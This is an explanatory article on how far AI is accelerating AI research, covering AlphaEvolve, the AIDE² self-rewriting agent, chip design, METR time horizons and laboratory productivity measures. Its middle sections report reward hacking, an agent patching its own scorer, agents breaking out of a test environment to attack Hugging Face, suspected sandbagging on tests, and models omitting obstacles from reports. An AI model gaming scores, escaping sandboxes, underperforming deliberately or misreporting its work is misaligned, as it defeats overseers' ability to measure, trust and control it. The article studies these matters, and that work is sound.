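With s = 1.23, the saving is about 0.19 × f. A 1% saving implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even eliminating its running time entirely would have saved only about 5%. Making every routine in training 23% faster would save 19%. Training is also only part of a research cycle. In the invented 30-day cycle from the first section, which includes 20 days of training, a 1% saving in training time comes to about five hours.

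AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it rewrote a circuit that went into the design of an upcoming AI chip. The time it saves engineers may matter more. Google DeepMind reports that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

This is a clear case of a model speeding up the training of its successors, but the loop is weak. The next Gemini is ready slightly sooner, while AlphaEvolve's search procedure stays as its engineers wrote it. People also choose what to optimize. Alexander Novikov, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that the team looks for critical pieces where a speed-up would have the most impact.

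### An agent that rewrites a research agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) applied the loop to an agent that does machine-learning research. The system, AIDE², has one loop inside another.

- In the inner loop, a research agent gets a piece of code, a score to raise and a fixed budget in dollars. It writes new versions until the money runs out and then submits one.
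- In the outer loop, a second agent reads the research agent's code and past results and proposes a rewrite. The system runs the rewritten agent on a whole set of tasks and keeps it if its grade beats the best so far.

The tasks cover machine-learning engineering, optimisation puzzles like those in programming competitions, and improvements to other agents' scaffolds. The research agent sees a public score as it works, but its grade comes from private data that it never sees. This precaution proved useful, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public score.

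The researchers started with a stripped-down version of an older agent from their company, Weco AI. The main baseline was the company's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years. Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the production agent's 0.749. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and included its entire history in every prompt for drafting or improving a solution. The final agent rotated among five strategies, such as a conservative one and an aggressive rewrite, and every five steps it tried a different strategy on its best solution. It also read a short summary instead of the full history. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times smaller than the starting agent's, depending on the benchmark, which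 left more of a fixed budget for new attempts.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

| Agent | Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | Machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench) | Research codebases (FML-Bench) | Weather model (WeatherBench 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| Best after 47 rounds | 1713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
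| Best after 85 rounds | 1790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Production agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

The gains over the starting agent are well supported. The comparison with two years of human engineering is weaker than it looks. On research codebases, the final agent's lead is far smaller than the margin of error, and the weather benchmark is a single task with three runs. The final agent clearly won on programming contests, but the production agent had done no better there than the stripped-down one.

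A better scaffold can sometimes substitute for a better model. On programming contests, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final agent's scaffold, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the starting scaffold. On machine-learning contests, however, the final agent's scaffold did not measurably improve Fable 5's performance.

The agents did not improve faster in later rounds. The system accepted rewrites at rounds 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. By round 47, the agents had made about 70% of their eventual gain on programming contests and nearly all of their gain on research codebases. Their scores on the other two benchmarks fell slightly after that round.

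There was little reason to expect acceleration, because the production agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all 99 rewrites, rather than the improved agents. In the notation of the first section, only x changed, while φ stayed fixed. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits, but that definition would also cover a team of engineers updating a product version by version.

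They tested the stricter claim separately, in what they call the ignition test. The best agent after 47 rounds ran the outer loop in three runs of 50 rounds, and the production agent did the same, starting from the same code. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The improved agent's average neared its final level after about 20 rounds, compared with about 40 for the production agent. But Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs per side too few to conclude anything, and say that a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive. The paper therefore shows that an automated loop can improve a research agent, but leaves open whether the improved agent is better at running the loop.

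### Models that redesign chip circuits

Hardware designers also describe circuits in code, so models can rewrite circuit designs too, although a new design takes many months to become a working chip. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which covers work on its own Jalapeño chip and on designs by the chipmaker AMD. Jalapeño runs trained models but does not train them. When OpenAI (2026) and Broadcom unveiled it in June, they said it had gone from design to production in nine months with help from OpenAI's models.

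The models rewrite part of a circuit's description, and software from Synopsys checks that the new circuit behaves like the old one and estimates its speed, power use and area. According to *OpenAI ускорила разработку чипов AMD* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, one redesigned multiplier took up 15% less cell area and needed one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes together cut the cell area of Jalapeño's vector unit by about 13% and its matrix unit by about 10%. The changes worked in the manufactured chip. For AMD, the models improved blocks of a future flagship graphics processor by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. AMD has sent some of those changes to production.

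OpenAI leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge the effect on AI progress. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* notes that the Jalapeño savings apply to individual logic blocks, not the whole chip, and that a 14% better combined measure doesn't make a graphics processor 14% faster. If the two units filled half the chip, for example, savings of 10% to 13% would shrink the whole chip by about 5% to 6%. OpenAI's claim that it got about a year's worth of improvements for AMD in under five months is the company's own estimate. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* adds that OpenAI has not disclosed which models it used for AMD or whether it adapted them for the work.

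Still, the Synopsys checks and the working silicon are better evidence that the designs are correct than most self-improvement research provides. They don't establish that smaller circuits lead to better models. A more efficient Jalapeño would make models cheaper to run, including any that design the next chip, but OpenAI's figures don't show how much sooner that chip would arrive.

OpenAI also tested its models on two small open-source processor cores. A design scored zero if it didn't work or took up more than 16 times the original area. Other designs scored up to 1.0, depending on their speed. All five models scored higher when designing a core from scratch than when improving an existing one. According to the iXBT report, OpenAI concedes that this is partly because the new designs could leave out functions that didn't affect speed in the test programs.

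### Scores that the systems did not set

Those missing functions are a mild example of the main objection to all these systems, which is that they improve against a score that people set and can raise that score through a gap in the test.

Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking, meaning a gain in the score without the intended gain in performance, on kernel optimization, a type of task that their loop had never used. An agent first made a kernel faster in an isolated speed test. The researchers then put the kernel into the training code of a real model, and counted it as reward hacking if the kernel crashed there or lost more than half of its speed-up. The starting agent did this in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32% and the production agent in 39%. The final agent improved on the starting agent even though nobody had selected for less reward hacking. An instruction that the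 loop added to every code-writing prompt, reminding the model that private data would decide its score, may be the cause, but the experiment did not isolate which change was responsible.

The Darwin Gödel Machine had a more obvious way to cheat, because its diagnosing model could see SWE-bench's private tests and could in principle have suggested changes that hard-coded the answers. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this. They warn, however, that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify the problem over successive generations.

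At present, people correct the scoring rules that guide these systems. AlphaEvolve's users write its evaluator, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that mathematical experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer the system towards valid solutions. A system that improved itself without human help would have to do this part of the work too.

A system can also fix flaws in how it is scored. In AIDE², one task's private scoring script failed every test case if any single case crashed, and the final agent's code includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the broken evaluation rather than exploiting it. But the fix would probably raise the agent's grade, so it doesn't show what the system would do if an honest repair would lower the grade. The patch also shows that the agent's code could affect how its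 own scoring ran.

Statistical tests can filter out rewrites that score well only by chance. If a useless rewrite has a 2% chance of beating the current best version by luck, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 99 such rewrites will do so. Every later round then builds on that rewrite. Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore make each change pass a statistical test before the system accepts it. But a flaw that reliably raises the score would easily pass this test.

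Iacob and colleagues (2026) evolve the evaluators alongside the agents they score, and Zhang and colleagues suggest doing the same with the tasks. A fixed test becomes less useful as agents learn its gaps, so harder tests and stricter judges could keep pushing agents to improve. However, if a score rises when both the agent and the evaluator have changed, the agent may have improved or the test may have become easier. To tell which, researchers have to run old and new agents on the same test and check the new evaluator against something outside the loop, such as human judgements or performance in actual use.

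Even an evaluator that passed such a check would only be better at measuring what it already measured. Chen and colleagues distinguish verifying a result from the earlier problem of choosing what is worth evaluating, and they argue that stronger verifiers help only with verification. In the experiments described here, people chose what to evaluate before the first round began.

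## AI agents that carry out AI research

A research project involves more than working towards a goal that somebody else has set. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether removing near-duplicate pages from its training text makes a model better at mathematics. Somebody has to:

1. choose the question, by deciding that it deserves the staff time and the chips
2. design the experiment, including what to compare, at what model size and over how many runs
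3. write the filter and the training code
4. run it all, and find out why one run crashed or gave a strange result
5. judge whether a gain of half a point is real and would still be there in a much larger model

AI agents now do much of the coding and debugging in AI research, but they rarely choose the research questions, and people still judge the results. This is partly because it is much easier to check whether code works than whether a question is worth studying.

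### Writing code and making it faster

Anthropic gives its Claude models code that trains a small language model and measures how much faster they can make the code run. Claude Opus 4 made it run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

That is a large change in eleven months. But a 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the starting code wastes about 98% of its running time, so the value of this skill to a laboratory depends on how much waste its engineers have left in their code.

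METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a similar test on code that was already heavily optimised. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes over 82 successive records since May 2024. METR had six AI models try to improve on the 78th record and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

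METR also compared the costs of agents and people. Interviews with two of the most active contributors, and separate estimates by an AI model, both suggested that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% speed-up. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would buy a speed-up of about 4%. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the agent and a person would buy the same improvement, and the agent is the better value only below it. The six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

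The starting code probably explains most of the gap between the 52-fold speed-up and the 1.5% one, though the comparison is rough because different models produced the two results. Agents can quickly remove waste that a good engineer would also find, but they have made much smaller gains on code that enthusiasts had already spent two years improving. A leading laboratory's main training code is presumably closer to that already improved code, which would also fit the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved on Gemini's training.

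Code that works may still not be good enough to use. SWE-bench, the benchmark on which the Darwin Gödel Machine improved itself, accepts a fix if it passes the tests. A March 2026 study, summarised in METR's *Notes*, found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' passing fixes. At that rate, an agent that scores 80% on the benchmark would produce acceptable fixes for about 40% of the issues. METR doesn't treat this as a hard limit, because the agents might do better with human feedback or more careful prompting. But giving feedback takes a person's time, which a score from automatic tests doesn't measure.

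### Choosing questions and judging results

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents were unlikely to have seen the answers in training because the papers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

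Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate. The authors also weren't neutral judges, since they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Still, it matters where the agents fell short. They completed the coding and experiments without help, but the authors, who knew the questions best, did not accept the resulting work.

Automated researchers had more success in an experiment in August 2026, when they mitigated ten alignment failures (cases in which a model acts against its developers' intentions). Known failures are easier to work on than open questions because someone has already found the problem, and whatever exposed it can help show whether a change worked. Mitigation can also make bad behaviour rarer without removing its cause. The result is encouraging for work on problems that people have already defined, but it provides little evidence about whether automated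 researchers can find new ones.

The speedrun offers a little evidence about the quality of agents' research ideas. According to The Decoder, the contest's maintainer thought the project could in principle use about 70% of the agents' ideas, but that many were not very original. He praised one low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5. The human contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. If that is typical of research, a person who can tell early which ideas will fail saves a lot of work, and so does an agent that can test many ideas with little effort. Agents seem better placed to do the second, at least where a trial uses few resources.

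Results are also harder to judge when the agent that did the work writes the report. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the finding in his newsletter, thezvi. If a report leaves out a failed control experiment, a researcher reading it could assume that the control was unnecessary.

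### How a time horizon is calculated

Case studies show what went wrong but are hard to compare across models. The most widely used general measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The calculation has four steps:

1. People with the right skills do each task, which gives its length.
2. The model attempts the same tasks, and software scores the attempts.
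3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two points on one such curve. That model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers imply that β is about 0.41, and the formula then gives the rest of the curve:

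| Time the task takes a person | Implied chance that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The curve is very flat, so a task 20 times as long as another might only halve the chance of success. A person who needs 95% reliability could hand over only the shortest tasks. The ends of the curve are extrapolations, so the 2-minute and 40-hour rows are rough estimates.

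Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success standard does not address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. That is a fair objection to the headline number, but the time horizon at 80% success has also risen. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, it increased ninefold, from 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 to about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. The 50% horizon rose at least threefold, from nearly 5 hours to at least 16. These increases can't be compared exactly, because METR enlarged its set of tasks in between and could give only a minimum for Mythos Preview. Still, they suggest that the models have become more reliable on long tasks and don't just complete them occasionally.

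The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every five months.

### Why long tasks are hard to measure

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every five months, that range covers about a year and a half of progress. David Rein of METR wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". As Lee explains, METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available. The data could therefore show that the model was better than its predecessors, but gave little indication of how much better.

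The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks. Most of the tasks used to measure the original time horizons took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the larger set now in use, but METR still treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. It also cautions on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may not measure some models.

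Long tasks are expensive to make. Timing three people who each spend 40 hours on one task costs $18,000 at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for the speedrun. Long pieces of real work also tend to involve other people, changing goals and disputes about whether the outcome is good, and software can't score those.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks were too artificial even before they ran out. METR itself lists ways they differ from real work. For example, software scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight and mistakes rarely have consequences. Witkin adds that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, and concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace skilled workers. He is right that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do 12 hours of somebody's job. But he goes too far if he means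 that the trend is meaningless, because newer models solve tasks in this set that older ones could not.

Cheating causes a different problem. Suppose a model attempts twenty 8-hour tasks, solves eight honestly and passes another four by exploiting a gap in the scoring. METR would have three options:

| Treatment of the four cheats | Success rate on 8-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon, with β = 0.41 |
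|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 60% | 16 hours |
| Leave out | 50% | 8 hours |
| Count as failures | 40% | 4 hours |

The same behaviour gives horizons that differ by a factor of four because the curve is flat. The real calculation uses tasks of many lengths, which reduces the effect, but less so at the top of the range, where there are few tasks. None of the three options is clearly right. A model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if the loophole had not been there.

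In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Tests can also understate a model's abilities. In a November 2026 update, METR reported that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their alignment from tests of their abilities, often because the setting looks fake. A model that recognises a test could do worse on purpose. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did this on some biology tests, though he has no direct proof and offers it as the explanation that best fits mixed results.

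### Shorter horizons on real research tasks

AI companies have started to publish how well their agents perform on real internal work. OpenAI released success rates for tasks of different lengths in September 2026, Google DeepMind followed with a similar chart, and OpenAI updated its data in November. From these data, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

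These lengths are far shorter than those projected from benchmarks. Naam projects METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The projected 80% horizons are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times its internal figure, and roughly 6 hours for Google, 41 times its internal figure.

Part of the gap comes from whose time is counted. METR times people with general programming skills, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' figures reflect how long their own experts would take, that difference could account for a factor of up to ten. That would leave a factor of three or four, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain. The 9-hour and 6-hour figures are also somewhat uncertain because they are projections, not direct measurements.

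Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. A constant difference between experts and generalists would not explain this, because it would not change the growth rate. One possible explanation is that researchers may give the agents trickier tasks of the same length as they come to trust them, which would hold the success rate down while the agents improve.

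Naam's title overstates the data, since METR's charts describe performance on METR's tasks, as METR has said. But if self-improvement depends on a laboratory's own work, success on that work is more relevant, and there models still succeed only at tasks measured in minutes.

### OpenAI's research intern

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of developing an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met this goal. According to the full definition quoted by Gear Live (2026), the intern is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live points out that OpenAI wrote this definition and also did the measuring and grading.

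OpenAI's evidence is mostly about how much its staff use agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Kahn reports that the median researcher spent more than $600 a day running agents, while researchers at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents now handled much of it. Experiments per researcher were the highest since the company began tracking them in January 2025.

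None of this measures how much research the agents contributed. The figure of 3.1 counts how long agents ran, so an agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much to it as one that spends the day solving the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the computing power available to researchers also grew substantially, so it is hard to tell how many of the extra experiments were due to agents.

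How often people had to step in is more informative. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That figure doesn't count failed tasks. If 60% of all such tasks succeeded, for instance, agents would have completed fewer than 30% without help. OpenAI's success charts also exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI. Four to eight hours is also well short of the "few days" in the definition.

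An intervention may be minor. A researcher who only has to answer one question during an eight-hour task still saves most of a day. The figures are therefore compatible with a very useful assistant, and the word "intern" implies no more than that.

Agent use grew at many stages of research between January and August, including coding and experiments, but agents still rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI writes in *The work now within reach* that people still set research priorities and judge results. The situation at Anthropic seems similar. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), its staff told METR that research there advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous work. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would set its own research questions. If the intern has mostly improved at other tasks, that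 is a much bigger step than the date suggests.

### The High threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding which AI abilities call for extra safeguards. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for AI self-improvement, one of the categories it tracks. In the 2025 version, a model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

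The High threshold is therefore about how much a model helps researchers, and a model can meet it while people make all the important decisions. Only the Critical threshold describes something like recursive self-improvement.

In July 2026, none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached it four months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, calls Astra the first model released outside the company to do so, which leaves open whether an internal model had reached it earlier. GPT-6.2 Sol, released on the same day, stayed below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

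OpenAI based its assessment on five tests, which it divides into an initial and a secondary stage:

| Test | Stage | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a small program that runs faster on an OpenAI chip than a reference version and gives the same output |
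| NanoGPT | Secondary | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve a trained model on a given task by training it further, with limited time and computing power |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train a model on competition data and predict examples it has not seen |

Mowshowitz calls the result on the NanoGPT test a huge jump, which suggests that METR's speedrun results may already be out of date. He doubts that the five tests give a full picture, but considers them good enough when combined with what OpenAI's staff have seen of the model in daily use. He also notes that Astra and Sol are very close on OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index. The ruling therefore seems to be based on particular research skills rather than a large difference in general ability.

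Outsiders would have trouble tracing those skills back over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 System Card* lists four self-improvement tests (OpenAI PRs, MLE-Bench, PaperBench and OPQA), and only MLE-Bench reappears among the five, in a revised form. Changing the tests is reasonable when the old ones become too easy for models, but it makes "High" partly OpenAI's judgement of its own product. That judgement brought OpenAI extra obligations, so it had little to gain from exaggerating the model's abilities.

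All five tests give the model a problem that someone else chose, and a computer can score four of them. Debugging a failed experiment comes closest to scientific judgement because the model has to interpret a confusing result, but the failure has already been identified. The tests are a fair measure of research engineering, but a model could pass all five and still do what the agents in the NeurIPS projects did, building everything correctly enough to run but arriving at results that the researchers would not accept.

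## How much AI is speeding up AI laboratories now

A model can do well on research engineering tests without making its laboratory much faster. Researchers can gauge the laboratory's speedup from the share of work that AI does, the productivity gains that staff report, experiments that measure productivity, and the pace at which new models improve. These measures have produced very different results. At Anthropic in 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code, staff said that AI made them about 12 times as productive, and new models improved about twice as fast as before. In METR's experiments, AI slowed programmers down in early 2025 and had no clear effect later that year.

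### The share of the work that AI does

Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, that share was in the low single digits before February 2025, and Anthropic's leadership puts it above 90% when including scripts and experimental code.

The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of speed. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If the engineer now writes 20 and Claude writes 80, Claude's share is 80% but the total is unchanged. Claude's share would also be 80% if the engineer still wrote 100 lines and Claude added 400, which is five times as much code as before.

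Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa (2026), writing for METR, argues that the figure still implies a large gain. If each line is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, he concludes, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. He presents this as his own opinion, with which others at METR disagree, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. A simple model, cruder than a full economic analysis, shows what the conclusion depends on:

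research output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

Here s is the share of research time spent on coding before agents arrived. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 1.5 when s is a fifth, 2 when it is a third and 2.8 when it is a half. If the new code also takes twice as many lines as the old to do the same work, the real increase is only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of 1.6 when s is a third. So an uplift above 2 is quite possible, but a count of merged lines can't establish it.

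In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue for more direct measures than benchmarks, which may not reflect how much real research AI has automated. Anthropic published one such measure in September, the R&D Automation Index, which rates AI's role in the company's research from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people oversee it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90%, and it had not reached AL5 in any area.

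The index is more informative than a count of code, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work. The index also measures Claude's share of the work rather than the speed of research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up has to come partly from the work that people still lead with Claude's help.

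### What people report and what experiments find

METR's 2025 trial (quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*) is the main reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but AI had increased their time by 19%.

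On those averages, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, but the developer would believe afterwards that it had taken 80. The developer would therefore overestimate the speed of working with AI by a factor of about 1.5, and would think AI had sped up the work when it had slowed it down. Outside experts were no more accurate. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning specialists had predicted 38%.

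The tools in that trial ran mostly on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so its finding of a slowdown is out of date. METR began a second study in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated an effect of 4% for the new developers, with a confidence interval from 15% in one direction to 9% in the other. AI could therefore have sped them up, slowed them down or made no difference.

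METR nevertheless thinks that AI probably did speed up open-source developers by late 2025, because its study tended to miss the people and tasks that benefited most. If AI halves the time for five of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 25% overall. But a developer who doesn't want to risk doing those five without AI may keep them out of the study, and the researchers would then find no saving. This problem gets worse as AI becomes more useful. METR is redesigning the study, but neither experiment covers the models of 2026 or the staff of a leading laboratory.

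Most of the evidence on individual productivity at the laboratories comes from employees' own estimates. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees about Claude Mythos Preview, and the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output. Anthropic thought the true figure was a bit lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that the company had not explained what it asked or how long people had spent answering. Those are reasonable complaints, since a quick answer to a vague question is hard to interpret.

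By October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. A few months earlier, they had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. The later estimate comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. METR considers the poll answers very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them, Infobae reports.

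Overconfidence like that in the 2025 trial would not be enough to explain the number, since dividing 12 by 1.5 still leaves 8. But people may also interpret the question differently. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, rather than how long the same tasks would have taken without it. With AI, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. The gain in speed is huge, but the gain in value may be small because nobody would have bothered with the task before.

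Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the company as a whole might be only twice as fast. If staff work takes up 55% of a research cycle and waiting for computers takes up the rest, making staff 12 times as fast only doubles the speed of the cycle.

### How an index turns test scores into a pace

The pace of capability progress is the measure closest to what matters for recursive self-improvement, but no single benchmark can track it for long. Models soon get nearly everything right on an old benchmark, and they start near zero on a new one. A capabilities index gets around this by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. In the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the statistical model has this form:

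expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. On an invented benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, one at 170 88%, and one at 180 95%. Fitting the formula to many models and benchmarks at once puts all the models on one scale, even if some were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them.

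Anthropic's version, AECI, uses the same method and adds the company's internal benchmarks (abstatisticalconsulting, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*). The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, so a score means little by itself. Researchers look instead at the points gained per year, and measure acceleration by dividing the rate in a recent period by the rate in an earlier one.

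The method has weaknesses that matter most for the newest models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, lists several that applied to Claude Mythos Preview. Most benchmarks were too easy for it, few tests and models connected the internal data to the public data, and a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could have changed how strong the model looked. Easy tests make the estimate less reliable. On the invented benchmark, going from 150 to 160 on the index raises the score by 23 points, but going from 170 to 180 raises it by only 7, so a few questions with faulty answer keys could shift a strong model's estimate a lot. Reading a doubled slope as twice the progress also assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress at every level.

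Progress in AI capabilities can speed up for reasons other than AI-driven research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the ECI grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning at the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) compared several curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Epoch AI again attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. The pace of progress had therefore already nearly doubled once when Claude was writing almost none of Anthropic's code, so a second doubling would be proof of AI-driven research only if other explanations failed.

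### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to rule them out from inside the company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and they published their conclusions on 5 November. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the report at length. Anthropic gave METR access to:

- benchmark results and AECI scores for unreleased models
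- records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- staff surveys, code counts and spending on AI agents
- documents about research that agents had done on their own
- about 15 interviews with key staff, with particularly sensitive topics excluded

METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and in a few cases the company withheld information it considered too sensitive. Still, outsiders had never seen this much of a leading laboratory's data on the question.

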